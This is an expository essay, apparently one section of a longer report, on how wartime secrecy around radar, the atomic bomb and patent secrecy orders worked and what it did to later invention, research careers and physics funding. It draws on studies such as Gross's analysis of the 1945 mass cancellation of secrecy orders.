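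The other important secret was plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. According to Ord, German physicists had the same idea by July. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies, and then went back to the neptunium paper that had been in print for three years. Keeping plutonium secret therefore seems to have failed against Germany, the intended target, but worked for a while against the Soviet Union.

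But silence could also give the secret away. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flerov had co-discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and a Soviet colleague later said that the lack of any American response to that discovery had also helped convince the Soviets, according to a history quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. Still, Soviet intelligence had obtained a summary of the British bomb study in September 1941, before Flerov wrote, so the missing articles supported what spies were already reporting.

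Katja Grace examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions. Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it. His later efforts did keep many sensitive results out of print, and seem to have encouraged other scientists to withhold theirs. Grace thought these efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. The later work on graphite supports her caution about how much they mattered.

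### Compartments and spies

When General Groves took charge of the bomb in September 1942, responsibility for secrecy passed from the physicists to the Army. The early procedures were improvised. That year, one Cornell physicist ended a long report with the note "we need a stamp" after having to write "secret" by hand on every page.

Groves enforced secrecy through a system of background checks, oaths, codenames and compartmentalization. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but so many left and were replaced that about half a million worked on it in total. Most of them could build and run the factories without knowing what the product was for.

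Compartmentalization worked much less well at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its scientists were working on problems that cut across physics, chemistry and explosives, and many objected to being kept apart. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules. Oppenheimer, the director, insisted that the scientific staff discuss the whole problem together, and Groves reluctantly allowed a weekly colloquium. Internally, Los Alamos therefore operated more like the Rad Lab than like the rest of the Manhattan Project. Groves also let Isidor Rabi of the Rad Lab come and go as a consultant, a rare exception to his rules.

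Soviet agents got into the laboratory despite its security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British mission in August 1944 and passed on very detailed documents about implosion, the use of explosives to compress a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also described the implosion bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied details of its explosive charges. Fuchs may have benefited from the laboratory's internal openness, but Greenglass learned valuable things by doing his job, so stricter limits on sharing information inside the laboratory would not have stopped every leak. A Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typewritten pages.

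Groves later admitted to Congress that his security measures had worked better against the press, allied nations and legislators than against spies. The historian Jonathan Hunt recounts this in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

Historians disagree about how much the spies mattered. Ord reports a common estimate that they saved the Soviet Union one to two years, mainly by telling it about plutonium in 1943. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two other contributors to the roundtable, read Wellerstein's book as showing that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. The answer depends on whether the Soviets were short of ideas or of materials. They had very little uranium, and the head of their programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward their first plutonium reactor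 by about a year. Soviet engineers also had to test their own metals and glues, even where they had full American details. If materials were the main constraint, learning about plutonium early would have saved much less than two years.

### The Smyth Report

By early 1944 Groves's officials were planning what to tell the public once the bomb had been used. They reasoned that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect, according to the Energy Department history *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. Scientists would soon leave for universities and start talking, so they needed clear rules about what they could discuss. Groves asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the project, to write its history. The War Department released his account within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki.

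Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote rules for what the history could include. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, explains that each item had to pass a test in each of three groups:

- It was important for understanding the project, or of real interest to scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the bomb had worked.
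- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The rules excluded information about the construction of the bomb itself. Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without authorization faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

The report reveals a great deal about the physics, because that was the least secret part, and much less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. This kept secret what Groves most wanted to protect. It also encouraged the public to believe that the bomb depended on a secret of physics, which made later disclosures look more dangerous than they were.

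Officials did not keep all sensitive information out of the first version. It contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

### The Tolman Committee

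Scientists and contractors wanted more information released than the Smyth report contained. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy, and Tolman assembled a committee that included Oppenheimer and Lawrence. The committee, whose first report was classified, did not believe that hiding scientific information could add to national security in the long term. It accepted that secrecy made sense if a war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that secrecy would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

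The committee sorted the project's research and production topics into three categories: those to release immediately, those whose release would help the nation's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret. It compartmentalized even this declassification review, giving each reviewer only the relevant part of the list because the full list would have revealed the shape of the project.

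To release a document, a laboratory director proposed it, a scientist with expertise in the field checked it, and an Army declassification officer made the final decision. As with the radar textbooks, reviewers also had to make sure that publication would not harm the government's patents. The Army released only what the guide explicitly listed as unclassified, until scientists complained that the committee had meant to leave room for judgment.

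By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents, while the Publication Board was already selling copies of reports from other wartime programmes. Many outside scientists dismissed the output as insignificant. OSTI's defence is that the reviewers spent much of the year writing detailed guides, and the figures for 1947 support it. That year, about 120 reviewers examined some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Laboratories presumably submitted papers that were likely to pass, but the high approval rate suggests that slow procedure, more than refusal, held back basic research.

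### Restricted Data and the 1951 order

Congress replaced the Army's control with a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. During the debate, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada persuaded members to stiffen the penalties for disclosure. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Information left the category only if the five commissioners decided that publishing it would not harm "the common defense and security".

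Ordinary classification begins when an official decides to mark a document, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The definition also applies no matter who produced the information, so on its face a private person could create Restricted Data by working something out at home.

The Act did direct the AEC to encourage the exchange of scientific information, but it also prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. In 1948 the commission began letting laboratory directors release papers in certain fields without central review if the papers contained no Restricted Data. More than half of the papers that AEC laboratories published in 1949 were released this way.

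In September 1951 President Truman's Executive Order 10290 extended ordinary classification from the military to civilian agencies, including departments with no part in making weapons. The order spread a wartime practice across the peacetime government, but a later president could replace it. President Eisenhower did so two years later with an order that gave fewer agencies the power to classify. Restricted Data remained under the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress could alter.

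### *The Progressive*, 1979

The government tested the widest reading of that statute in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb, mostly from encyclopedias and other public sources. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. The Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's powers, offered to remove the sensitive parts. The editors refused because they wanted a public fight over secrecy. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred publication.

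To keep the article out of print, officials had to argue that it was accurate and dangerous, and in doing so they revealed that Morland was on the right track. They also had to show that the information was still secret. In May 1979 a researcher helping the American Civil Liberties Union with the case found a weapon report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified it by mistake. In 1973 about 25 reviewers had gone through 388,092 documents there in 33 days, roughly 470 per person per day. Government auditors later concluded that 6 percent of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret.

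A Justice Department lawyer admitted that nobody could know "what was out there". The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The law had stopped a private citizen for several months from publishing conclusions drawn largely from library books, but no higher court decided whether it could do so permanently. Michael Falcone, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that secrecy officials have long feared such a ruling because courts might use the government's own laws to dismantle the system. Two reviews that the Energy Department began in the 1990s recommended narrowing the category. One would have removed privately generated information from it, and the other would have ended the "born secret" rule.

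### Why radar opened and the bomb did not

The Soviet Union was the main rival in radar as well as in atomic weapons, so rivalry alone cannot explain why only one of them stayed secret. But it did affect when information was released. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to release more, but the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 and leaks about the hydrogen bomb prevented it. After the Cold War, in December 1993, the Department of Energy announced what it called its largest declassification ever. By then officials had another reason to keep the remaining secrets, because even an obsolete American design could help a terrorist group or a country trying to build its first bomb.

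The Atomic Energy Act explains more. The armed services could release radar information simply by deciding to, whereas Restricted Data stayed secret until someone showed that it was safe to publish. If officials did nothing, radar secrets could drift into the open but atomic ones could not. Still, secrecy could last without a special statute, as wartime research on submarine warfare did. Nor did the Act prevent large releases. The Energy Department gave these figures in the mid-1990s, and Quist reports them:

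| Field of atomic energy information | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | about 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | about 50% | 1993 |

It is unclear how anyone would measure a percentage of "information", and the department was promoting its own openness at the time. But the order matches the AEC's successive declassification guides. The same law and the same agency and its successors governed all four fields, and the foreign rival was the same, so none of these can explain why some fields opened forty years before others.

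An agency's own interests can also prolong secrecy. OSRD closed and had to hand its results to someone, while the AEC and its successors continued to operate. In the late 1940s, AEC officials withheld files on human radiation experiments partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. But the AEC also wanted to create a nuclear power industry, so in 1955 and 1956 it had 35 scientists and engineers review 30,773 classified reports, and it released 10,916 of them. The armed services also outlasted OSRD and could have kept its radar secrets.

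The release of civilian nuclear power technology fits the commercial demand explanation well. Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that companies could build reactors, and the AEC began releasing most of the relevant technology the following year. Industry had also wanted radar. But commercial demand does not explain why basic science was released first. Scientists wanted it, and it was the hardest knowledge to keep secret. The Manhattan Project's senior reviewers warned Groves in August 1946 that "the facts of nature" could not stay classified for long.

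How long secrecy lasted therefore seems to have depended most on the kind of knowledge. Other physicists could rediscover the basic science, and engineers needed reactor technology for peaceful purposes, just as airlines and shipping companies needed radar. The detailed design of a nuclear weapon has almost no civilian use, so few people outside government had a practical reason to press for its release, and the statute kept it secret by default.

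The most useful atomic knowledge was often the least dangerous, but uranium enrichment is the exception, because its usefulness is hard to separate from its danger. Power companies need enriched uranium for fuel, and the machines that enrich it can also produce material for bombs. When European governments wanted to commercialize gas centrifuges in the 1970s, they created a category of information that firms could see with a lighter security clearance. The United States did the same in 1978 for a planned plant in Ohio. Both arrangements gave industry access to some of the technology without making it public.

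## What did wartime secrecy orders do to later invention?

Patents allow a better test of the effects of wartime secrecy than radar or the bomb, because we can't observe what engineers would have built if those had never been secret. During the war, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, then cancelled nearly all of them on a single day. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the cancellation to estimate the harm the secrecy had done.

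### How the orders worked

On 1 July 1940 Congress revived the secrecy order, a power from the First World War. The commissioner of patents could issue one if he thought disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first an inventor who disobeyed risked only losing the patent. In 1941 Congress introduced penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and prohibited inventors from applying for patents abroad without permission.

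Each application went first to one of 65 examining divisions, where the primary examiner forwarded anything that seemed related to national defence to reviewers from the armed services, the War Production Board, OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War. One recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, but lifting an order required all four bodies to agree, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play safe and leave orders in force. Inventors had no right of appeal. They could offer the invention to the government, but could sue for compensation for its use only after receiving a patent.

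A War Production Board reviewer said he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. About 4 percent of all patent applications became secret, but in each field's peak year the share reached 71 percent in cryptography, 62 percent in synthetic resins and rubber, and 61 percent in radar. Between 20 and 40 percent of the secret patents belonged to companies and individuals without OSRD contracts, who could not sell their inventions commercially and had no government customer for them. National Cash Register stood to lose its British patent rights because the American order prohibited it from pursuing an application there.

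### The mass cancellation of 1945

On 30 August 1945 the patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, signed a General Rescinding Order. It cancelled all secrecy orders effective 30 November, except those an agency asked to keep. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Reviewers picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would make secrecy seem good for an invention. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year.

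The cancellation offers a way around this problem, because orders that began at different times ended together. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class and filing year, and tracked how the gap changed over the war. If secrecy did harm, secret patents from 1940 should have fared worse against their contemporaries than those from 1945. The delays fit this pattern, as an order added about 2.5 years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940, 1.3 years for one filed in 1942, and no measurable time by 1944.

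Gross found 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He also had 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered and left open, which he used to check whether the review itself made a difference. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the cancellation did not cover them, so his results can't show how secrecy affected the most closely guarded inventions of the war.

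The comparison would fail if reviewers had become choosier as the war went on, because secret patents from 1945 would then have done better simply by being better inventions. But Gross found no mention of a change in standards in the agencies' records. The share of reviewed applications that became secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, so reviewers may have become less choosy, which would make the harm look smaller than it was. The missing orders also make the harm look smaller, since some secret patents must have been counted in the comparison group.

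Citations are also an imperfect measure. The Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, so earlier ones are lost, though this should affect secret and open patents of the same age about equally. Examiners chose most citations to show which earlier inventions a new one resembled. A citation therefore shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

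### The missing follow-on inventions

Among owners without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than comparable patents that reviewers had left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as expected given their greater importance. The 13-point difference between the two years is nearly 15 percent of the average, since 86 percent of all patents were cited at least once.

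Gross found no such effect for OSRD contractors, or for all owners taken together. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with their suppliers and partners, which may explain why he found no effect for them. He also found no effect on companies' citations of their own earlier patents, which makes sense because their researchers already knew about those inventions. Secrecy mostly changed whether a patent received one or two citations, with no detectable effect on the chance of receiving four or more.

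The harm came early in a patent's life. Secret patents from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by an invention filed three years later, and 19 points more likely after four years. From five years on, there was no clear difference. Gross concluded that there was a "lost generation" of work building on the secret inventions, but that inventors had not permanently forgotten them.

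A polymer from the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company illustrates the delay. Irving Muskat and Franklin Strain applied for a patent on it in late December 1941. The Patent Office sent a letter ordering them "to in nowise publish or disclose" the invention and suggesting that they offer it to the Secretary of War or the Navy. The office added that the order did not mean the invention had any value. Examiners could keep working on the application until it was ready to be allowed, but then had to hold it. On 18 September 1945 the office's weekly gazette printed the General Rescinding Order, which would lift the secrecy order on the polymer on 30 November unless the commissioner wrote to say otherwise.

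Gross did not trace this application further, so the remaining dates are estimates based on averages. Secret patents filed in 1941 took an average of 5.2 years to issue, which would put this one in early 1947. Patents filed that year that never went to the reviewers took an average of 2.3 years, which would have been the spring of 1944. Chemists who filed their own applications in 1944 and most of 1945 therefore could not build on the polymer unless they had permission to see it. Those are the third and fourth years after filing, when Gross found citations missing.

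### Companies that left the field

Gross also followed patent owners from 1930 to 1960. All of them had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order, so he compared heavily affected owners with lightly affected ones. The table shows how much less likely an owner was to patent in a field after the war if all its wartime applications in that field were made secret than if almost none were.

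| Type of owner | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without an OSRD contract | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| With an OSRD contract | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |

The effect was still present when the data ended in 1960, fifteen years after the secrecy orders were cancelled. It came mainly from owners who had more than three quarters of their applications in a field made secret, some of whom stopped patenting altogether.

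Gross doubts that these owners kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, because large companies are usually the most responsive to that choice, whereas here small companies reacted most. He suggests that companies that had moved their staff and equipment into another field would have found it costly to move back. The return of secrecy orders as a peacetime policy in the early 1950s may also have discouraged them.

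One of the largest estimates is that owners whose prewar patents all fell in one field became up to 85 percentage points less likely to patent at all. This estimate deserves less trust because the heavily affected owners in this group were already patenting less in the late 1930s, before anyone had received a secrecy order.

### Products kept off the market

To see whether secrecy kept products from customers, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them in secret patents.

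| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Other terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is the weakest of Gross's results because it rests on one company and a few dozen terms, most of them from other companies' patents. Customers may also have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere.

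### Did the secrets stay out of print?

Gross tested this by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He counted how often each appeared from 1935 to 1955 in the text of non-secret patents and in the millions of volumes scanned by Google Books. If the secrets had leaked into print, words from secret patents should have spread during the war as fast as the others.

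Gross compared how often books used words from secret patents and words from patents that reviewers had considered but left open, and found no difference between the two groups before 1945. In 1945 the use of words from the secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher through 1955. Words from the open patents showed no such jump. The secret inventions were more important on average, so their vocabulary would probably have spread sooner if their owners had been free to talk. This is good evidence that wartime secrecy worked, at least in keeping the inventions from the public.

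The secrecy cannot be credited entirely to the orders, because classification was restricting much of the same information. The test also measures how widely people used a word in Google Books, not whether an enemy knew about the invention, so it would not detect a spy copying a patent application. Gross gives "fission" as an example of a word from a secret patent, but physicists had been publishing on fission since 1939.

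### The collapse of scientific exchange after 1914

Secrecy orders hid individual inventions from people who could still read almost everything else, whereas the First World War cut scientists off from whole countries. Foreign journals arrived late, conferences excluded the other side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects of this isolation using lists of the world's university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

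After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. Scientists more likely stopped citing this research because they had not seen it than because they refused to credit the enemy. If they had refused, they should also have stopped citing the enemy's older work, but citations to prewar research did not fall in the same way.

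Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research with fields that had depended on research from home. American biochemists had relied on work from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied more on American work. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. "Magnetron", a new term from the period for the tube behind microwave radar, appears 9,638 times in later patents.

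The war disrupted science in many other ways, so the economists checked whether those could explain the decline. The decline remained after they allowed for separate trends in each field within each camp and left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate.

Both studies find that researchers produce less when they lose access to other people's work, and that those who keep access mostly avoid this decline. OSRD contractors could share some secrets, and their patents showed no loss of citations. Scientists who had relied on research from their own country's allies had no significant fall in output. A government can therefore reduce the harm secrecy does to research by sharing the secret with more people, though this also increases the risk of a leak.

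The studies differ on which knowledge matters most. Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to the top 1 percent of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent, and that the most productive scientists lost the most output. Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on a patent's chance of becoming heavily cited. Perhaps the most valuable war inventions still reached enough contractors for others to build on them, but his data are not enough to tell.

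Neither study estimates the total loss of invention. It may have been small, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after the war. Gross could not find a clean comparison to show how fast those fields would have grown without the orders.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

Officials at the August 1945 meeting that produced the mass cancellation also discussed keeping the power to issue secrecy orders in peacetime. Several feared that this would lead inventors to hide their work and would slow technical progress. Congress kept the power anyway in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act preserved the wartime restrictions and penalties, but each order now lasted one year unless an agency renewed it, and inventors could now appeal.

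The patent commissioner now has less discretion than in 1940. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the commissioner must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. Orders can cover inventions made entirely with private money, as cryptographers learned in 1978.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The online article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024, with later figures added) puts the total at 6,543 in 2025, when agencies added 102 orders and lifted 30. That total is more than half the number issued during the Second World War. New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and Air Force.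 Of the 356, 145 only restricted exports, and none was imposed on a private inventor, compared with 25 the year before.

Agencies still use the power far less often than they did in wartime. Squires (2026) reported 475,233 new patent applications in fiscal 2025, or about 4,700 for every new order. The number of orders in force keeps growing because agencies cancel so few. Cancellation may also come too late to help the inventor much. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any invention released that year had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one.

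## Where did the wartime researchers go, and who was shut out?

Secrecy orders drove some companies out of their old fields permanently. Most scientists from the war laboratories returned to their old profession, but the armed services now paid for much of the work in it.

The Rad Lab employed 6,215 people over its five years. When it closed in December 1945, most of the staff returned to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later hired many of them. University administrators had doubted that able scientists would willingly return to heavy teaching, poor equipment and low pay. At the Rad Lab, a physicist could order an instrument just by signing for it, a purchase that might have taken long faculty discussions before the war.

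The laboratory's leading figures did very well. Lee DuBridge, the director, became president of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1946. Isidor Rabi and his former student Norman Ramsey helped organize Brookhaven National Laboratory, which universities in the eastern US shared. Denis Robinson, who had represented the British radar programme at MIT, founded a company that made particle accelerators. He found that mentioning the Rad Lab was an "open sesame" with leading physicists. Ten members later won Nobel Prizes, but this is weak evidence that working there made their careers. Five of them were among the first twenty staff, whom the organizers had picked because they were already outstanding.

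### MIT's electronics laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory

MIT began planning a peacetime electronics laboratory in August 1944. Researchers worried about what would happen when OSRD stopped paying, according to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*. In March 1946 three branches of the armed services jointly signed a contract to support the laboratory. The Research Laboratory of Electronics opened that July in the Rad Lab's old plywood building, with 26 of its former staff and about a million dollars' worth of its surplus equipment. The services paid $600,000 a year and MIT added $50,000. A special rule allowed people with wartime experience to hold research jobs while studying for their degrees.

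The laboratory's administrators stressed that the contract paid for basic, unclassified research and did not restrict publication. But a committee of military scientists oversaw the work, much of which concerned microwave tubes, missile telemetry and secure communications. One of the first large jobs was Project Meteor, a secret Navy programme on guided missiles. Students still wrote open theses on general problems that came out of it. Researchers could therefore return to normal publication without giving up military money.

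Researchers had few places outside the military to go for large grants. Bush had proposed a civilian foundation for basic research, run by scientists, but Senator Harley Kilgore wanted one that would spread its money more widely and answer to elected officials. Their dispute helped delay the National Science Foundation until 1950. By August 1946, the Office of Naval Research had placed 177 contracts worth $24 million with 81 universities and laboratories. Some scientists preferred military funding. *Science after 1940* (Hashimoto 1998), a review of historians' work on the period, quotes DuBridge calling the new foundation "wholly unsuitable for the support of large research projects".

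The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the start of the Korean War in June 1950 brought many Rad Lab veterans back into weapons work. In 1950 the Pentagon asked the electronics laboratory to double its budget and take on applied military research. The Air Force also wanted a radar network to warn of Soviet bombers, a job so large that MIT founded a separate organization, Lincoln Laboratory, to do it in 1951. Many of Lincoln's first employees had worked at the Rad Lab, and it copied much of the Rad Lab's project management. Albert Hill, for example, had been DuBridge's doctoral student before the war. He worked on radar at MIT, became director of the electronics laboratory in 1949, and then moved to Lincoln as its director. Lincoln soon had 2,000 staff and a budget of nearly $20 million a year.

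MIT moved much of its applied military research to Lincoln Laboratory, so the electronics laboratory could concentrate on basic science. The electronics laboratory grew from five research groups in 1946 to thirty in 1961, and by then had trained roughly 300 doctoral students. The separation was never complete, because graduate students could do their research at Lincoln and Lincoln sponsored projects on campus.

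Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a large part of American physical research and physicists' working hours had been related to national security for fifteen years. Ernest Pollard had led one of the Rad Lab's divisions. If we credit the war with practices in place by 1945, it created the contracts and personal connections that tied these physicists to the military. The Cold War supplied most of the later money and the reason to return to weapons work.

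### How OSRD money changed places

It is hard to follow many individual careers, but patents record where inventors lived. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) used patents to measure how OSRD's spending affected American invention over the following decades. They transcribed the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, added Manhattan Project patents, and identified 3,137 patented inventions the agency had funded. They then linked these to every US patent granted between 1920 and 1979.

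Their unit of comparison was the "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated, in simplified form:

log(patents in a cluster in year t) = β(t) × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

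The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes nationwide changes from year to year. β(t) then measures how far clusters with a higher OSRD share pulled ahead in each year.

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, but Gross and Sampat found that clusters with more and less OSRD funding grew at similar rates during the 1930s. This makes it less likely that the heavily funded ones would have pulled ahead anyway. Those clusters surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then began to grow faster than the rest. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, returned to their prewar level afterwards, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level.

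| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patents in 1960 | Double the OSRD share | 20% more |
| Patents in 1970 | Double the OSRD share | 30% more |
| Patents in 1970 | Top quarter of funded clusters against unfunded ones | 60% more |
| Jobs in electrical manufacturing industries, 1980 | Counties with OSRD research in that industry against those without | about 90% more |
| US patents after the war in the most heavily funded technologies | British and French patents | over 40% more |

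The employment estimate is less reliable than the others, because Gross and Sampat had no employment figures from before the war to compare with.

Inventions that built directly on OSRD patents did not explain why the effect lasted, and neither did patents by OSRD's own contractors or postwar government research. The remaining explanation was that local growth reinforced itself. Companies moved research into the successful areas, new firms started there, and inventors increasingly built on their neighbours' work. Places that had depended on one dominant company came to have many companies.

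Gross and Sampat also matched staff of the Rad Lab and its sister laboratory at Harvard to their later patents, and found that these people did not drive the growth either. This suggests that the war laboratories mattered more for the companies and other inventors they attracted than for what their staff later invented. But the study cannot show who moved where, who got a better job or whose career suffered. Gross and Sampat decided against tracking all inventors because names are hard to match across decades and the typical inventor has only one patent. Physicists who returned to teaching would mostly be missing from patent data anyway.

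The estimates also measure differences between places, not the total gain. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, so some of the growth elsewhere may have come from research that moved there. All of the effect came from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s. Kilgore had warned during the war that OSRD was concentrating research in a few elite institutions, and Gross and Sampat conclude that he was right to worry.

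### Did military money redirect physics?

The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military money had changed which questions American physicists asked. *Physics in the 20th Century*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Kaiser, 2020), cites Forman's figures showing that the military provided 96 percent of funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Shares this high probably include Atomic Energy Commission funding, although the commission also paid for research on fundamental particles. The scale of the change is not in dispute, and Galison writes in *Physics between War and Peace* that "no aspect of science funding remained unchanged" after the war.

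Forman cited a comparison that found American atomic physicists more practical and more interested in instruments than their European counterparts, a difference he attributed to the Americans' work on weapons. Stuart Leslie, who studied MIT and Stanford, found that military topics had entered the textbooks. He thought the real loss was the research that nobody did, though he accepted that no one could know exactly what it would have been.

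Daniel Kevles replied that there was no "true" physics for the military to distort. In Hashimoto's summary, some subjects, such as particle physics, follow their own logic towards a deeper understanding of nature, while many others have always taken their problems from technology, as fluid mechanics did from ships and aircraft. Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, objected that MIT and Stanford were unusual and that military funding took several forms. Some paid for weapons research, but some, such as the Defense Department's Project THEMIS, supported universities in general. THEMIS gave $94 million to 82 institutions between 1967 and 1971. Geiger argued that university research would have been far smaller without such money, and that this would have been a greater distortion.

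The early history of lasers shows why it is hard to separate the military's influence from that of physicists. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, a physicist who had invented a new kind of microwave amplifier, to organize a conference on related techniques. According to Physics Today, the Office's scientists believed these techniques were revolutionizing microwave technology. Townes and a committee from the main American research organizations named the subject "quantum electronics". The Navy was promoting work it found useful, but physicists had already begun that work, and they defined the field.

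Kevles convincingly objects to the word "distortion", but his objection does not refute the weaker claim that physicists would have studied somewhat different things if someone else had been paying. Geiger's point is also compatible with that claim, since military money could both enlarge physics and change its mix of subjects. The comparison with Europe is the closest thing to a test, but European physicists had other reasons to build fewer instruments, because their countries were poorer and recovering from the war.

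Hashimoto thinks that "distortion" fits technology better than science. Bell Laboratories, for example, developed silicon transistors to meet military demand for parts that could survive heat and radiation, while Japanese companies concentrated on germanium ones. He also reports an argument from the 1984 book *The Militarization of High Technology* that people on classified projects could not learn what other groups were doing, so they became narrow specialists and were less useful to civilian industry. If this was common, compartmentalization harmed researchers even when it did not stop them from working, but the argument does not establish how common it was.

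### The boom and bust in physics training

Government money also affected where researchers worked and how many people became physicists. Funding cuts in the 1950s led Boston University to close an optics laboratory it had inherited from Harvard, and veterans of the group formed the core of a new company, Itek, in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the US government sharply increased spending on physics and engineering. According to the optics society Optica, American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1960 and about 1,600 in 1970, a faster rise than in any other field.

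Kaiser calls this a "scientific manpower" bubble. Around 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that lacked a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. Other federal support tightened too, and the number of new physics doctorates fell by nearly half over the next decade. Students who had entered the field when money was plentiful graduated into a much worse job market.

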